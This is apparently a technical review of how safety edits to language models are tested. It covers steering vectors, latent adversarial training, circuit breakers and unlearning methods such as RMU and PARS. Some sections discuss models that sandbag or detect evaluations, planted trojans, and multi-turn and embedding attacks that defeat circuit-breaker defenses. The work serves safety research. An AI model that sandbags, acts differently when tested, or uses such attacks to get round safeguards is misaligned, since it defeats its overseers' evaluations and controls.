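A developer can also add a persona vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterward. This pushes the model toward the unwanted trait during training so that the weights have less to learn. Suppose the training data favor a reading of 36 and the model starts at 11. If the developer adds the vector at every step, it supplies the other 25, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. When the developer stops adding the vector, the reading should return to about 11.

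The developer no longer changes the activations of the finished model, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine the reading. The reading is still a weak check, because the model may have learned the trait along another direction.

Scoring the model's answers is a better check, since it measures the trait in the text. A second language model can do the scoring, but its scores may not be independent of the vector. If the contrasting prompts, the test questions and the judge's instructions all come from one description of the trait, a gap in that description affects all three. A description of sycophancy that mentions only excessive praise could produce a vector that suppresses praise and a judge that scores only praise. The model might still agree with users' false claims, and the judge would not detect it. Reusing the extraction prompts as test questions would make the problem worse, as would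 using the same judge to select the examples used to build the vector and to grade the steered answers. New questions written by a different author, and human labels for some of the answers, would make the scores more independent.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, also from 2025, removes directions instead of adding them. The developer chooses directions that represent unwanted concepts and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training data without using those concepts. Afterward the model runs normally, with nothing removed. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method's developers measured how often this happened with and without the removal. Because this test measures the model's answers rather than the removed directions, it could have revealed a failure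 even if the directions had disappeared as planned. Nanda, who worked on the method, says it seems to work to some extent and cites it to support his argument that gradient descent takes the easiest route.

### Testing whether a direction affects behavior

A developer can test whether a model uses a direction by removing it and seeing whether the behavior stops, or by adding it where the behavior is absent and seeing whether the behavior appears. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues also proposed a recovery test, in which the developer removes the concept completely, restores only the activity along the direction, and sees whether the behavior returns.

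Adding a direction to a model's activations and removing it can give different results. Suppose a model lies when either of two signals, *a* or *b*, is present, and a bonus prompt produces both. Removing *a* doesn't stop the lie because *b* is enough, but adding *a* to an ordinary prompt produces a lie. Now suppose the model lies only when both signals are present. Removing *a* stops the lie, but adding it to an ordinary prompt has no effect because *b* is missing. A developer who wants to eliminate a behavior therefore needs to test removing the direction, even if adding it produces the behavior.

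Steering has large effects on refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4 percent of a set of harmful requests, and with 91.2 percent when the researchers altered its activations along directions associated with refusal.

Any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes, so the developer also has to try other directions, with disturbances of equal size to make the comparison fair. Bajwa and Poesio found that their probe directions had different lengths, so adding them with the same coefficient would have moved the activations by different amounts. They rescaled the directions so that one unit always moved the activations by the gap between the classes. In the example with v = (3, 4), one unit would move the reading by 25.

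Matching the size of a random control to the size of the edit is harder when the developer removes directions. An activation of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component of only 100/√4096, or about 1.6, along a random direction. If its component along v is 30, removing v changes the activation about twenty times as much as removing the random direction. The random removal would have almost no effect, so v would look special even if any other change of length 30 had the same effect as removing v. A fairer comparison would subtract a random vector of length 30. Directions for unrelated concepts make a stricter comparison than random ones, because the model is more likely to use them.

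The choice of layer can also favor the probe. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones has its highest AUROC, 0.814, at layer 63. Ten random directions at that layer average 0.476, with a spread of about 0.10. But layer 63 was the probe's best layer on the same 120 prompts used for this comparison, and the random directions were not each scored at their own best layer. With that spread, the best of 50 independent random directions would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on average. The probe still does better, but by a much smaller margin. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the same layer selection to twelve neutral directions as to its probes.

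### A direction that detects tests but barely changes behavior

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran both a reading test and a behavioral test in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

The researchers computed difference-of-means probes from six datasets at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 480 in total. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, but for later experiments they chose one with an AUROC of 0.816 because it worked better on new kinds of prompts. Random directions at the same layer reached 0.517, and a classifier using only prompt length reached 0.584. So the chosen probe detected more than length, although the researchers had also used the test data to choose its layer.

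They then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It answered 58.6 percent correctly under normal instructions and 15.6 percent when told to sandbag. They tried to undo the sandbagging by steering, and measured how much of the difference they recovered:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The steering used both the probes and features from a sparse autoencoder, including some features unrelated to testing. The comparison condition added a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use. The recovery figures are easier to interpret when converted back to accuracy.

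| Intervention on the sandbagging model | Recovery | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering with the probes | under 5% | under 17.8% |
| Feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Best sparse-autoencoder feature | 25% | 26.4% |
| Sentence added to the prompt | 83% | 51.3% |
| Guessing at random among four options | 21.9% | 25.0% |

The emoticon feature, which is unrelated to tests, recovered almost as much accuracy as the best feature. Both results are close to what random guessing would produce. A sandbagging model scores below chance because it avoids answers it knows are right, so disrupting that avoidance raises its accuracy to 25 percent even if the model then guesses at random. With 1,000 questions, the best feature's accuracy is only about one standard error above guessing. Nguyen and colleagues called their feature results ambiguous and said steering might only have added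 noise. The sentence in the prompt did more than add noise, because the model could not have reached 51.3 percent by guessing.

The probes may have failed for at least two reasons. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model does not use its representation of being tested when it sandbags on these questions. This is plausible because the model was explicitly instructed to sandbag, so it did not need to work out whether it was being tested. The steering may also have been too weak, since they added the normalized probe vector at only one layer and multiplied it by at most 1. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that in 35 models the best probe for evaluation context is typically a little before the middle of the network, but that changing behavior takes strong steering across several layers. A failed test with weak steering at one layer therefore does not show that the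 model does not use the direction. The developer should increase the strength until the model's ordinary abilities begin to suffer, and report the effect at each step.

A probe can also separate two kinds of prompt without predicting how the model will respond to any given one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that detect test prompts with peak AUROCs above 0.70 in six models. It also compares each prompt's probe score with a judge's rating of how much the model wrote about being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, so the probe's ranking accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in the judge's ranking. An edit that lowered this probe's AUROC to 0.5 would therefore give little reason to expect the model to write less about being tested.

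### How latent adversarial training works

Steering adds a vector that the developer has chosen in advance. Latent adversarial training searches for the perturbation that does the most damage, then trains the model to behave well in spite of it. The developer picks a layer and splits the model there. Let f be the part up to that layer, g the part after it, x a prompt and y the desired answer. Training solves

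min over weights of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

where L is the loss on the desired answer, δ is the perturbation and ε limits its length. The inner search usually takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows too long. An outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss with δ in place.

Developers hope that a perturbation can trigger a failure without their having to find a prompt that does. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this with trojans, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat, each of which made the model output a fixed nonsensical text after a keyword. They then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples, without the keywords,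 while perturbing its activations at layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they trained other models with random perturbations of the same length and with adversarial perturbations at the input.

Perturbing the hidden layer removed the same trojans better than perturbing the input with one dataset, but worse with another. In some runs, all three kinds of training made a trojan harder to remove. The researchers found the method sensitive to the choice of layer and saw no principled way to choose ε, since nobody knows what a perturbation of a given length corresponds to in the model.

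In this version the search is untargeted, because it looks for any perturbation that makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the search targeted by giving it a specific bad answer ỹ to produce:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The outer step still trains the model to give the good answer. The training perturbed activations at four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt tokens. Targeted training did about as well as untargeted training against some attacks and much better against others.

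Their tests on trojans were independent of the edit in that the scoring used only text and the models had to resist inputs that the training had not included. They took five models in which other researchers had planted trojans, trained them without the real triggers, and then tested them with the triggers. A reward model scored how safe the answers were. For one trigger, the average score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and 2.7 when they added targeted perturbations.

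Their test on dangerous knowledge was less encouraging. Perturbations improved two unlearning methods, but after brief retraining on two examples, the models still regained an average of 59.9 percent of their lost performance, compared with 74.7 percent without the perturbations. Much of the knowledge probably remained available with or without the perturbations.

### Why resisting the trained perturbation is weak evidence

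A model that has gone through latent adversarial training should resist perturbations of the size and at the layer used in training, because the training loss measured that resistance. Casper and colleagues wanted models to handle unforeseen inputs, and they used perturbations only as a stand-in for those inputs.

A model can pass the check even though the harmful behavior remains. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer when a quantity z at layer 8 exceeds a threshold of 1. Harmful prompts in the training set have z = 0.2, and a perturbation of length 1 can raise z to at most 1.2, which is enough to produce the harmful answer before training. Training can fix this by raising the threshold to 1.3. No perturbation of length 1 then produces the harmful answer on those prompts, but the model still gives it when z exceeds 1.3.

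A new kind of prompt with z = 1.5 still produces that answer without any perturbation. On the old prompts, a perturbation of length 1.2 produces it, as does one of length 0.4 at an earlier layer if the layers in between triple its effect. Testing at several layers and perturbation sizes would reveal some of these weaknesses but could still miss the new kind of prompt.

Testing with perturbations at the layer and size used in training may not show that the model resists all of them. The search for the worst perturbation runs for a limited number of steps and can get stuck, so it may miss a harmful one. If the developer tests with the same search used in training, it is likely to miss the same kinds of perturbations again.

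Some versions of the training come very close to steering. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, put several methods into one formula and point out that some of them don't search for the perturbation. They calculate it as a difference of means:

δ = mean activation on benign prompts − mean activation on harmful prompts

During training, adding this vector makes the later layers process a harmful request as if it were benign, and the model learns to refuse anyway. If the developer then tests the model by adding the same vector, the test only repeats a training condition. It can reveal that the training failed, but a pass does not show that the model would refuse when something else makes a harmful request look benign.

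### Circuit breakers and the cosine check

Circuit breakers change harmful activations directly instead of training the model to withstand perturbations. Zou and colleagues used two collections of text, one with harmful responses and one with ordinary conversations, and kept a frozen copy of the original model. For harmful text, the loss compares the new activations h′ with the frozen copy's activations h:

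L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h′))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training therefore pushes h′ away from h until the angle between them is at least 90 degrees. For ordinary text, a second loss penalizes the distance between h′ and h to preserve the model's normal abilities. Only the first loss counts at the start of training, and both have equal weight by the end.

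The aim is to interrupt a harmful answer even if an attack has already got past the model's refusals. But the loss can reach zero while the harmful information remains. If training replaced every harmful activation h with −h, the cosine between the old and new activations would be −1 and the loss would be 0, but anyone could recover h by changing the sign. A newly trained probe would separate harmful texts from one another as well as before, and later layers could learn to use the reversed activations. Nothing suggests that real training finds this exact solution.

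For the same reason, the cosine is of little use as a final check. Zou and colleagues plotted the cosine between the original and edited models' activations on harmful responses. It changed sharply from layer 10, one of the two layers they had trained on, and they concluded that the method had its intended effect on the activations. The plot confirms that the training worked as designed, and it covered an intermediate layer and responses that the researchers had written for the test. But training had optimized this cosine, so the plot is poor evidence that the model had lost the ability to cause harm.

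The researchers had better evidence from the model's outputs. Across ten test conditions, including plain requests and several kinds of attack, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1 to 3.8 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most of the attacks had not been used in training. A text classifier scored the answers, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. They limited their claims to conversations with a single request and response.

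### What different tests found

Attacks succeeded far more often in later tests of the same edited models. One of the original ten conditions perturbed the numerical representation of the input, and it succeeded 9.6 percent of the time on the edited Llama-3 model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to this kind of test and reached 100 percent on circuit-breaker models. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result may not carry over to people who can only type prompts. It does show that the earlier figure reflected the limits of the search as well as the strength of the defense.

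In another test, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that 54.2 percent of automated attacks using ordinary conversation over several turns succeeded against the circuit-breaker model.

They also tried to detect the harmful responses from the model's activations by training a small neural network as a probe at layer 20, one of the two layers the edit had targeted. The probe's training examples came from the edit's own training data. It was 99.9 percent accurate on held-out examples of the same kind, but in five successful conversations they had verified by hand, it tended to classify the harmful responses as benign. The probe therefore failed on the same kind of input as the edit did, and a developer who relied on its 99.9 percent accuracy would have had no warning of either failure.

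The figures of 3.8 and 54.2 percent come from different sets of requests and different judges, so their ratio means little. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for testing defenses, describes this as a common problem and attributes much of the difficulty of comparing studies to bugs, inconsistent assumptions about the attacker, and judges whose criteria vary or go unreported. Comparisons within a study are safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the same conversation-based test on the original Llama-3 model and found success rates only slightly higher than on the edited one. The edit therefore made little difference against this kind of attack, even if the exact rates are uncertain.

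Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models can refuse an elaborate, optimized attack but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. They trace this to two sources of error. The first is failing to find the worst perturbation around each training prompt, which the inner search addresses. The second is using training prompts that don't represent what people will write, which more searching around those prompts can't correct.

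Their remedy uses a second language model to generate many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. For the main experiments, they kept 16 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors and trained with perturbations around each prompt. This gave considerably better robustness than earlier methods that relied on fixed datasets. They also proved that if the loss never exceeds M and the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts is at most τ, the risk on real prompts differs from the risk on generated ones by at most 2Mτ. With M = 1 and τ = 0.2, a measured risk of 0.1 could mean a real risk as high as 0.5. Nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts, so a developer cannot calculate τ and still needs to test on prompts from another source.

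Chen and colleagues think that widening the range of prompts is not enough, because most methods, including Hu and colleagues', still train against a narrow set of harmful answers. A model might learn to stop one style of compliance, such as a direct list of instructions, and still give the same information as fiction or code. Their search therefore looks for several perturbations at once and needs no target answer. It applies each perturbation at an early layer and averages the resulting change at a deeper layer over many prompts. These average changes form the columns of a matrix, and the search maximizes the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is large when the changes are strong and different. Two identical changes of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 3√2, or about 4.2, while two perpendicular ones have a nuclear norm of 6, so finding a second kind of failure raises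 the norm.

Different activations can produce the same behavior, so Chen and colleagues also grouped the model's answers by meaning and measured how evenly the answers spread across the groups. Their perturbations produced more varied harmful answers than earlier methods did. They tested the trained models without the perturbations, using seven kinds of text attack, including translated and coded requests, and a separate model graded the answers. They also measured how often the models refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would pass any test of harmful behavior.

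## Testing unlearned models with probes, and why probes disagree

Unlearning starts with a forget set, the data whose influence a developer wants to remove, such as one person's records, a publisher's articles, or papers on how to modify viruses. The usual standard for success is a retain model, trained the same way as the original but without the forget set. If unlearning worked perfectly, nobody could tell the unlearned model from a retain model. But training a retain model costs about as much as training the original, and unlearning is meant to avoid that cost, so researchers often test unlearned language models without one.

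Researchers probe unlearned models because a model's activations can encode an answer that its output doesn't contain. Some unlearned models pass one kind of probe but fail another, and some models that never saw the forget set also fail.

### How RMU scrambles activations

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge useful to someone building a weapon. It also introduced an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Like circuit breakers, RMU changes a model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on ordinary text, but it pushes all the changed activations toward the same point.

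Before training, the developer draws a random vector u of length 1 and keeps it fixed. For a token of forget-set text with the activation h′ at a chosen layer, the loss is

L_forget = ‖h′ − c u‖²

where the number c sets the length of the target. For ordinary text the loss is

L_retain = ‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the frozen copy's activation. Training minimizes L_forget + α L_retain and changes the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from GitHub as forget sets and Wikipedia text as the data to retain. For Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the cybersecurity ones, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on a general knowledge test only fell from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

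They then checked whether the unlearned model still had the answers internally. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on half the questions to choose among the four options from the model's activations, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, so Li and colleagues concluded that linear probes could not extract the unlearned information.

### Why passing that probe is weak evidence

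RMU's forget loss trains the model to give all dangerous text the same activation, c u, at the chosen layer. If the loss reached zero, every token of that text would have this activation, whatever the question was about, and no probe at that layer or later could tell one answer from another. The training objective would then guarantee the probe result, as with the cosine check on circuit breakers.

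The probe would have failed because the scrambled layer kept information about the question from reaching later layers. The weights of those later layers could still store the knowledge, since RMU doesn't change them. In Zephyr-7B, RMU leaves 29 of the 32 layers unchanged.

RMU doesn't change the activations in layers before the ones it edits, so a probe on those layers must get the same score before and after RMU. If the probe performs near chance, the edit can't be the reason.

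In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, and a signal can become much weaker without disappearing. Suppose an activation is (0, 3) when the right answer is A and (0, −3) when it is B, and the edit changes these to (60, 3) and (60, −3). Each part of a transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. After rescaling, the second number, which carries the answer, is only 5 percent as large as it would have been without the edit, so later layers may be unable to use it. An ideal linear probe would still have an AUROC of 1, but one trained on few examples, or with a penalty on large weights, could easily miss the signal. Li and colleagues trained on fewer than 2,100 questions, with at least 4,096 numbers per activation. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit its training questions perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

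*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) found that RMU works mostly by adding a large fixed vector to the activations, and that much, but not all, of the knowledge remains in the model. One of the benchmark's creators replied that their own tests assumed attackers could reach the model only through a company's interface.

Variants of RMU show how much a probe result can depend on the choice of target. One variant in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses the original activation plus a random vector r as the target. If r is the same for every text and training hits the target exactly, a linear probe's score becomes

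w·(h + r) + b = w·h + (b + w·r)

A fresh probe only has to learn a new constant, so it would do as well as one trained before the edit. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces the random vector with a direction for truthfulness. The resulting models scored higher on a truthfulness test and the unlearning still worked, so the edit partly acted as steering. If a developer then ran a truthfulness probe on dangerous prompts, the probe would detect the vector the edit added.

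### An early test on Harry Potter

Probes had found supposedly forgotten answers before RMU appeared. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text that replaced the books' names and terms with generic content. They had GPT-4 judge from the model's writing how familiar it seemed with the series, and this rating fell by 77 percent.

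In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues gave the same model trivia questions with two possible answers and trained linear probes on its activations. On easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately as they did in the original model. Only two of the 17 earlier studies they surveyed had looked for knowledge inside the model.

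This knowledge was also detectable without a probe, since the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia questions. The familiarity rating had mostly measured whether the model used the books' vocabulary, which the fine-tuning had trained it to avoid. Lynch and colleagues also compared the unlearned model with the original, not with a retain model that had never been trained on the books, so their probe results don't show how many questions were easy enough for a probe to get right without that training.

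### How outputs can hide what activations contain

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tried to prove that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its activations still encode. Their argument concerns the decoder, the last step of the model, which converts the final activation R into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

V = WR + b

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score has no effect on the probabilities. With two tokens, the scores (2, 0) give probabilities of 88 and 12 percent, and so do the scores (7, 5). If moving R along a direction v raises all the scores equally, the output therefore gives no clue about where R lies along v. The decoder's sensitivity to v is

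ε = min over λ of max over tokens i of |(Wv)ᵢ − λ|

which is zero when all the scores move together.

Let S be the sensitive fact, C the prompt with the text so far, and Z the next token. μ_S is the average position of R along v for a given S, and τ² is the variance of what is left over. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The theorem gives two bounds:

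I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S has a normal distribution. The first bound limits how much the output leaks about S, and it shrinks to zero with ε. The second is a lower bound on the information about S in the activation, and the decoder's matrix W doesn't appear in it. If μ_S is normal with a variance of 3, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the activation contains at least 1 bit about S, while the output leaks at most about 0.0004 bits.

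The proof treats the leftover variation in R as random noise independent of the prompt, but in a real language model the prompt and the text so far completely determine R. So once C is known, the sampled token gives no further information about S, even with a very sensitive decoder. The second bound is also vacuous when S has a finite number of possible values, because N(μ_S) is then 0. The theorem is better read as an illustration than as a description of unlearned models.

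*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) supports the main point with a simpler construction that uses no noise. The construction adds a vector z to a retain model's final activation R on every forget-set input, with z chosen so that Wz = 0. The scores don't change, because W(R + z) = WR, but a linear probe can detect the shift. An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 numbers per activation has at least 502 independent directions that leave the scores unchanged. A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers per activation, so it may have no direction that leaves the scores exactly unchanged, only some that barely change them.

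Image classifiers show that such edits are easy to make. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) applied several unlearning methods to only the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With every method, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94 percent to 0.01 percent or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed above 93 percent. The activations feeding into the last layer could not have changed, because the earlier layers were not modified.

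### Probes that write answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues examined whether unlearned language models behave similarly. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's decoder to write the forget set's answers from that layer's activations, without changing the rest of the model. They trained this generative probe on 80 percent of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20 percent.

The researchers used three benchmarks. Their forget set from TOFU has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, and an automated judge decides whether the model's answer implies the true one. MUSE-News has 100 news passages to continue and 100 short-answer questions, which they scored by word overlap. For WMDP, they rewrote the biology questions as open-ended ones and had a language model grade the answers.

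On TOFU, models unlearned with almost every method leaked more from their hidden layers than from their output. On MUSE-News, the models reproduced almost none of the passages when prompted normally, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of the text. Probes near the end of the network also answered more of the news questions than the models did.

RMU's results on WMDP are the most striking, because it had passed the linear probe test. It looked like the best of three methods when tested with multiple-choice questions, at 31.2 percent accuracy compared with 41.6 and 42.5 percent for the other two, but it leaked substantially more than they did when tested with generative probes.

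Reisizadeh and colleagues describe their probe as strictly stronger than a classifier, and point out that scrambling the ranking of four options is enough to defeat a multiple-choice test. However, the generative probe is also linear at each step, since it multiplies the activation by a matrix and applies softmax. It is much larger than the multiple-choice probe, which has four possible outputs and so has about 16,000 weights on a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. A decoder for Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, has about 131 million. The generative probe also starts from a decoder that can already write English, and it learns from every token of an answer instead of a single letter. The researchers changed all of these and the question format at once, so their results don't show which change made the difference.

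A probe with 131 million weights can also learn a lot from its own training data. On TOFU, it trains on 320 questions about 20 authors. If the split is by question, most authors appear in both the training and test sets, and the probe may learn from one question that an author writes about the sea and use this to answer another question about the same author. Holding out whole authors would prevent this. The test sets are also small, with 80 questions on TOFU and 20 on MUSE-News.

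One question in the paper is what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models output wrong years, but probes at layer 28 of all three produced the right one, 2005. This suggests that the information survived unlearning. However, the party involved celebrities and took place long before the news article in the forget set, so the model could have learned about it from other training data. A retain model would have shown whether it had, but the paper doesn't include one for any benchmark.

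Recovered answers can also overstate how much knowledge is left. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post about six unlearned versions of one model, found that recovery tests disagreed about which versions still had the knowledge. It also examined samples of the answers that had become correct in two versions based on RMU. Only 40 to 47 percent came with reasoning that supported the answer, compared with 60 to 63 percent of the answers that had been correct all along.

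### PARS, or training against the probes

Having found leaks with generative probes, Reisizadeh and colleagues built an unlearning method to close them. PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression) minimizes

L = L_f + α L_r − (β/k) Σ L_probe

L_f penalizes forget-set answers in the output, L_r preserves performance on other data, and L_probe is the error of the best generative probe at each of k chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, training increases even the best probe's error.

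PARS trains against probes that keep adapting, which Nanda considered riskier than training against frozen ones. The researchers applied it to layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of a 16-layer model for TOFU, and to layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of a 32-layer model for MUSE-News. A generative probe at one of those layers is therefore no longer an independent check. This limitation applies to the stag party example, where the probe on the PARS model produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of a year and the researchers present this as genuine erasure. That probe was at layer 28, where PARS had trained against the same kind of probe.

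Better evidence would come from fresh probes of another type, or from probes at layers that PARS did not train on. The researchers don't report such scores in the text or appendices. One chart of probe scores on the MUSE-News questions includes PARS, but they don't give its values or discuss the untrained layers.

They did run several tests that don't use probes. PARS adds its probe term to negative preference optimization (NPO), an existing method that trains a model to treat the forget set's answers as rejected ones. Plain NPO is therefore the fairest comparison. Lower scores are better throughout the table. Relearning means brief further training on part of the forget set, and leak@64 measures how much forgotten content appears when the model answers 64 times.

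| Test | Original model | NPO | Best other method | PARS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TOFU, entailment | 26.7 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, entailment after relearning | not tested | 20.4 | 22.4 | 20.4 |
| TOFU, leak@64 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 73.7 |
| MUSE-News, passages after relearning | not tested | 41.5 | 39.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, questions after relearning | not tested | 50.1 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
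| MUSE-News, leak@64 | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |

On TOFU, where lower is better, PARS starts 5.6 points below NPO, but both end at 20.4 after relearning. When the model answers 64 times, PARS is only 2.2 points better. Before relearning, it leads the best other method by 2.6 points on 400 questions, which is about one standard error and could be chance. The MUSE-News results are more encouraging, particularly for passages after relearning, where PARS reproduces about a third less than NPO. Suppressing what the probes could read may have made that text harder to recover.

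The paper's summary describes much larger effects than its tables. It claims "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, but entailment there is 13.0, about half the original model's 26.7. It claims an 82.7 percent reduction in leak@64, but the score fell from 84.3 to 73.7, a reduction of 13 percent. For MUSE-News after relearning, it claims that PARS cut reproduced passages by 61 percent and correct answers by 19 percent relative to SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The actual reductions from SAM's scores of 41.3 and 50.1 are 35 and 10 percent.

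The membership inference score for PARS on TOFU is hard to interpret without a retain model. Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data, here using the probabilities the model assigns to the text's least likely tokens. The score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other unlearning methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat a lower score as better, but a model that had never seen the text would probably assign those tokens only moderately low probabilities, and a score as extreme as PARS's could reveal which texts the developer had tried to remove.

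### Probes also find classes that a model never saw

Gao and colleagues tested whether unlearning has failed whenever a fresh probe finds the forgotten information, as in these results. They trained retain models, which are image classifiers trained without the class to be forgotten. A retain model never predicts the missing class, so its output accuracy on that class is 0. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its final activations, using labeled images from every class, including the missing one.

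On CIFAR-10, this probe recognized the missing class with 77.4 percent accuracy. The network had learned to detect shapes and textures that also distinguish classes it had never seen, and the probe's own training supplied the label. Even this network, the gold standard for unlearning, would have failed the test if the probe's result were interpreted in the usual way.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes in three of their experiments. NegGrad+ trains the network to do badly on the forgotten classes and well on the rest. SCRUB trains it to produce different outputs from the original network on the forgotten classes and similar outputs on the rest. The last method assigns random labels to the forgotten images. Tiny-ImageNet is a larger collection with 200 classes.

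| Data and classes forgotten | Original | Retain model | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 67.1% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | 75.0% | 85.2% | 67.2% | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 | 66.1% | 30.4% | 54.7% | 56.9% | 57.8% |

Every unlearned network would look like a failure without a retain model for comparison. On CIFAR-10, unlearning with random labels clearly leaves some information behind, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB don't, according to this probe. On Tiny-ImageNet, all three methods score far above the retain model.

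On CIFAR-100 the probe can't measure removal at all, because it does better on the retain model than on the original. For unlearning, it isn't enough that the probe works on the original model. It must do clearly better there than on a retain model. When it does, a developer can express the result as a fraction:

share remaining = (unlearned − retain) / (original − retain)

For random labels on CIFAR-10, this is (92.5 − 77.4)/(94.0 − 77.4), or about 0.91, so most of what the probe could detect from the original training remained.

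A probe score below the retain model's can mean that unlearning has gone too far. Gao and colleagues propose a remedy that ties each class's output weights to the average activation for that class, so that an unlearning method can't succeed only by changing the last layer. One version reduced the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2 percent, far below the retain model's 77.4, and they present such results as an improvement on retraining. If the goal is to remove the influence of certain data, 31.2 percent is too low, because a network that had never seen the class would have more useful activations for it. A lower score may be what the developer wants if the goal is to make the class hard to recognize even with new training. That goal can be reasonable for dangerous knowledge, but the developer should choose it before looking at the results.

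### Retain models also vary

Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on the same type of network, also trained on CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten. Their probe reached 45.1 percent on the retain model, compared with 77.4 percent for Gao and colleagues. The two teams trained their networks and probes differently. A developer who used one team's baseline to judge the other's models could be wrong by more than 30 points.

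The two studies' results are much closer when each score is compared with that study's own retain model. SCRUB scored 74.8 percent in one study, 2.6 points below the retain model, and 46.0 percent in the other, 0.9 points above it. In both studies, the probe results gave little evidence that SCRUB had left information about the class in the model.

Other measurements by Yong and colleagues did find a difference. They trained ten retain models with different random seeds to see how much such models vary, and kept another as a control. They compared activations using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree on which images are similar, with 1 meaning complete agreement. On the forgotten class, pairs of retain models scored between 0.78 and 0.84, the control averaged 0.80, and SCRUB averaged 0.52. SCRUB was outside the retain models' range on all six measures,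 while the control was inside it on five and inconclusive on the sixth.

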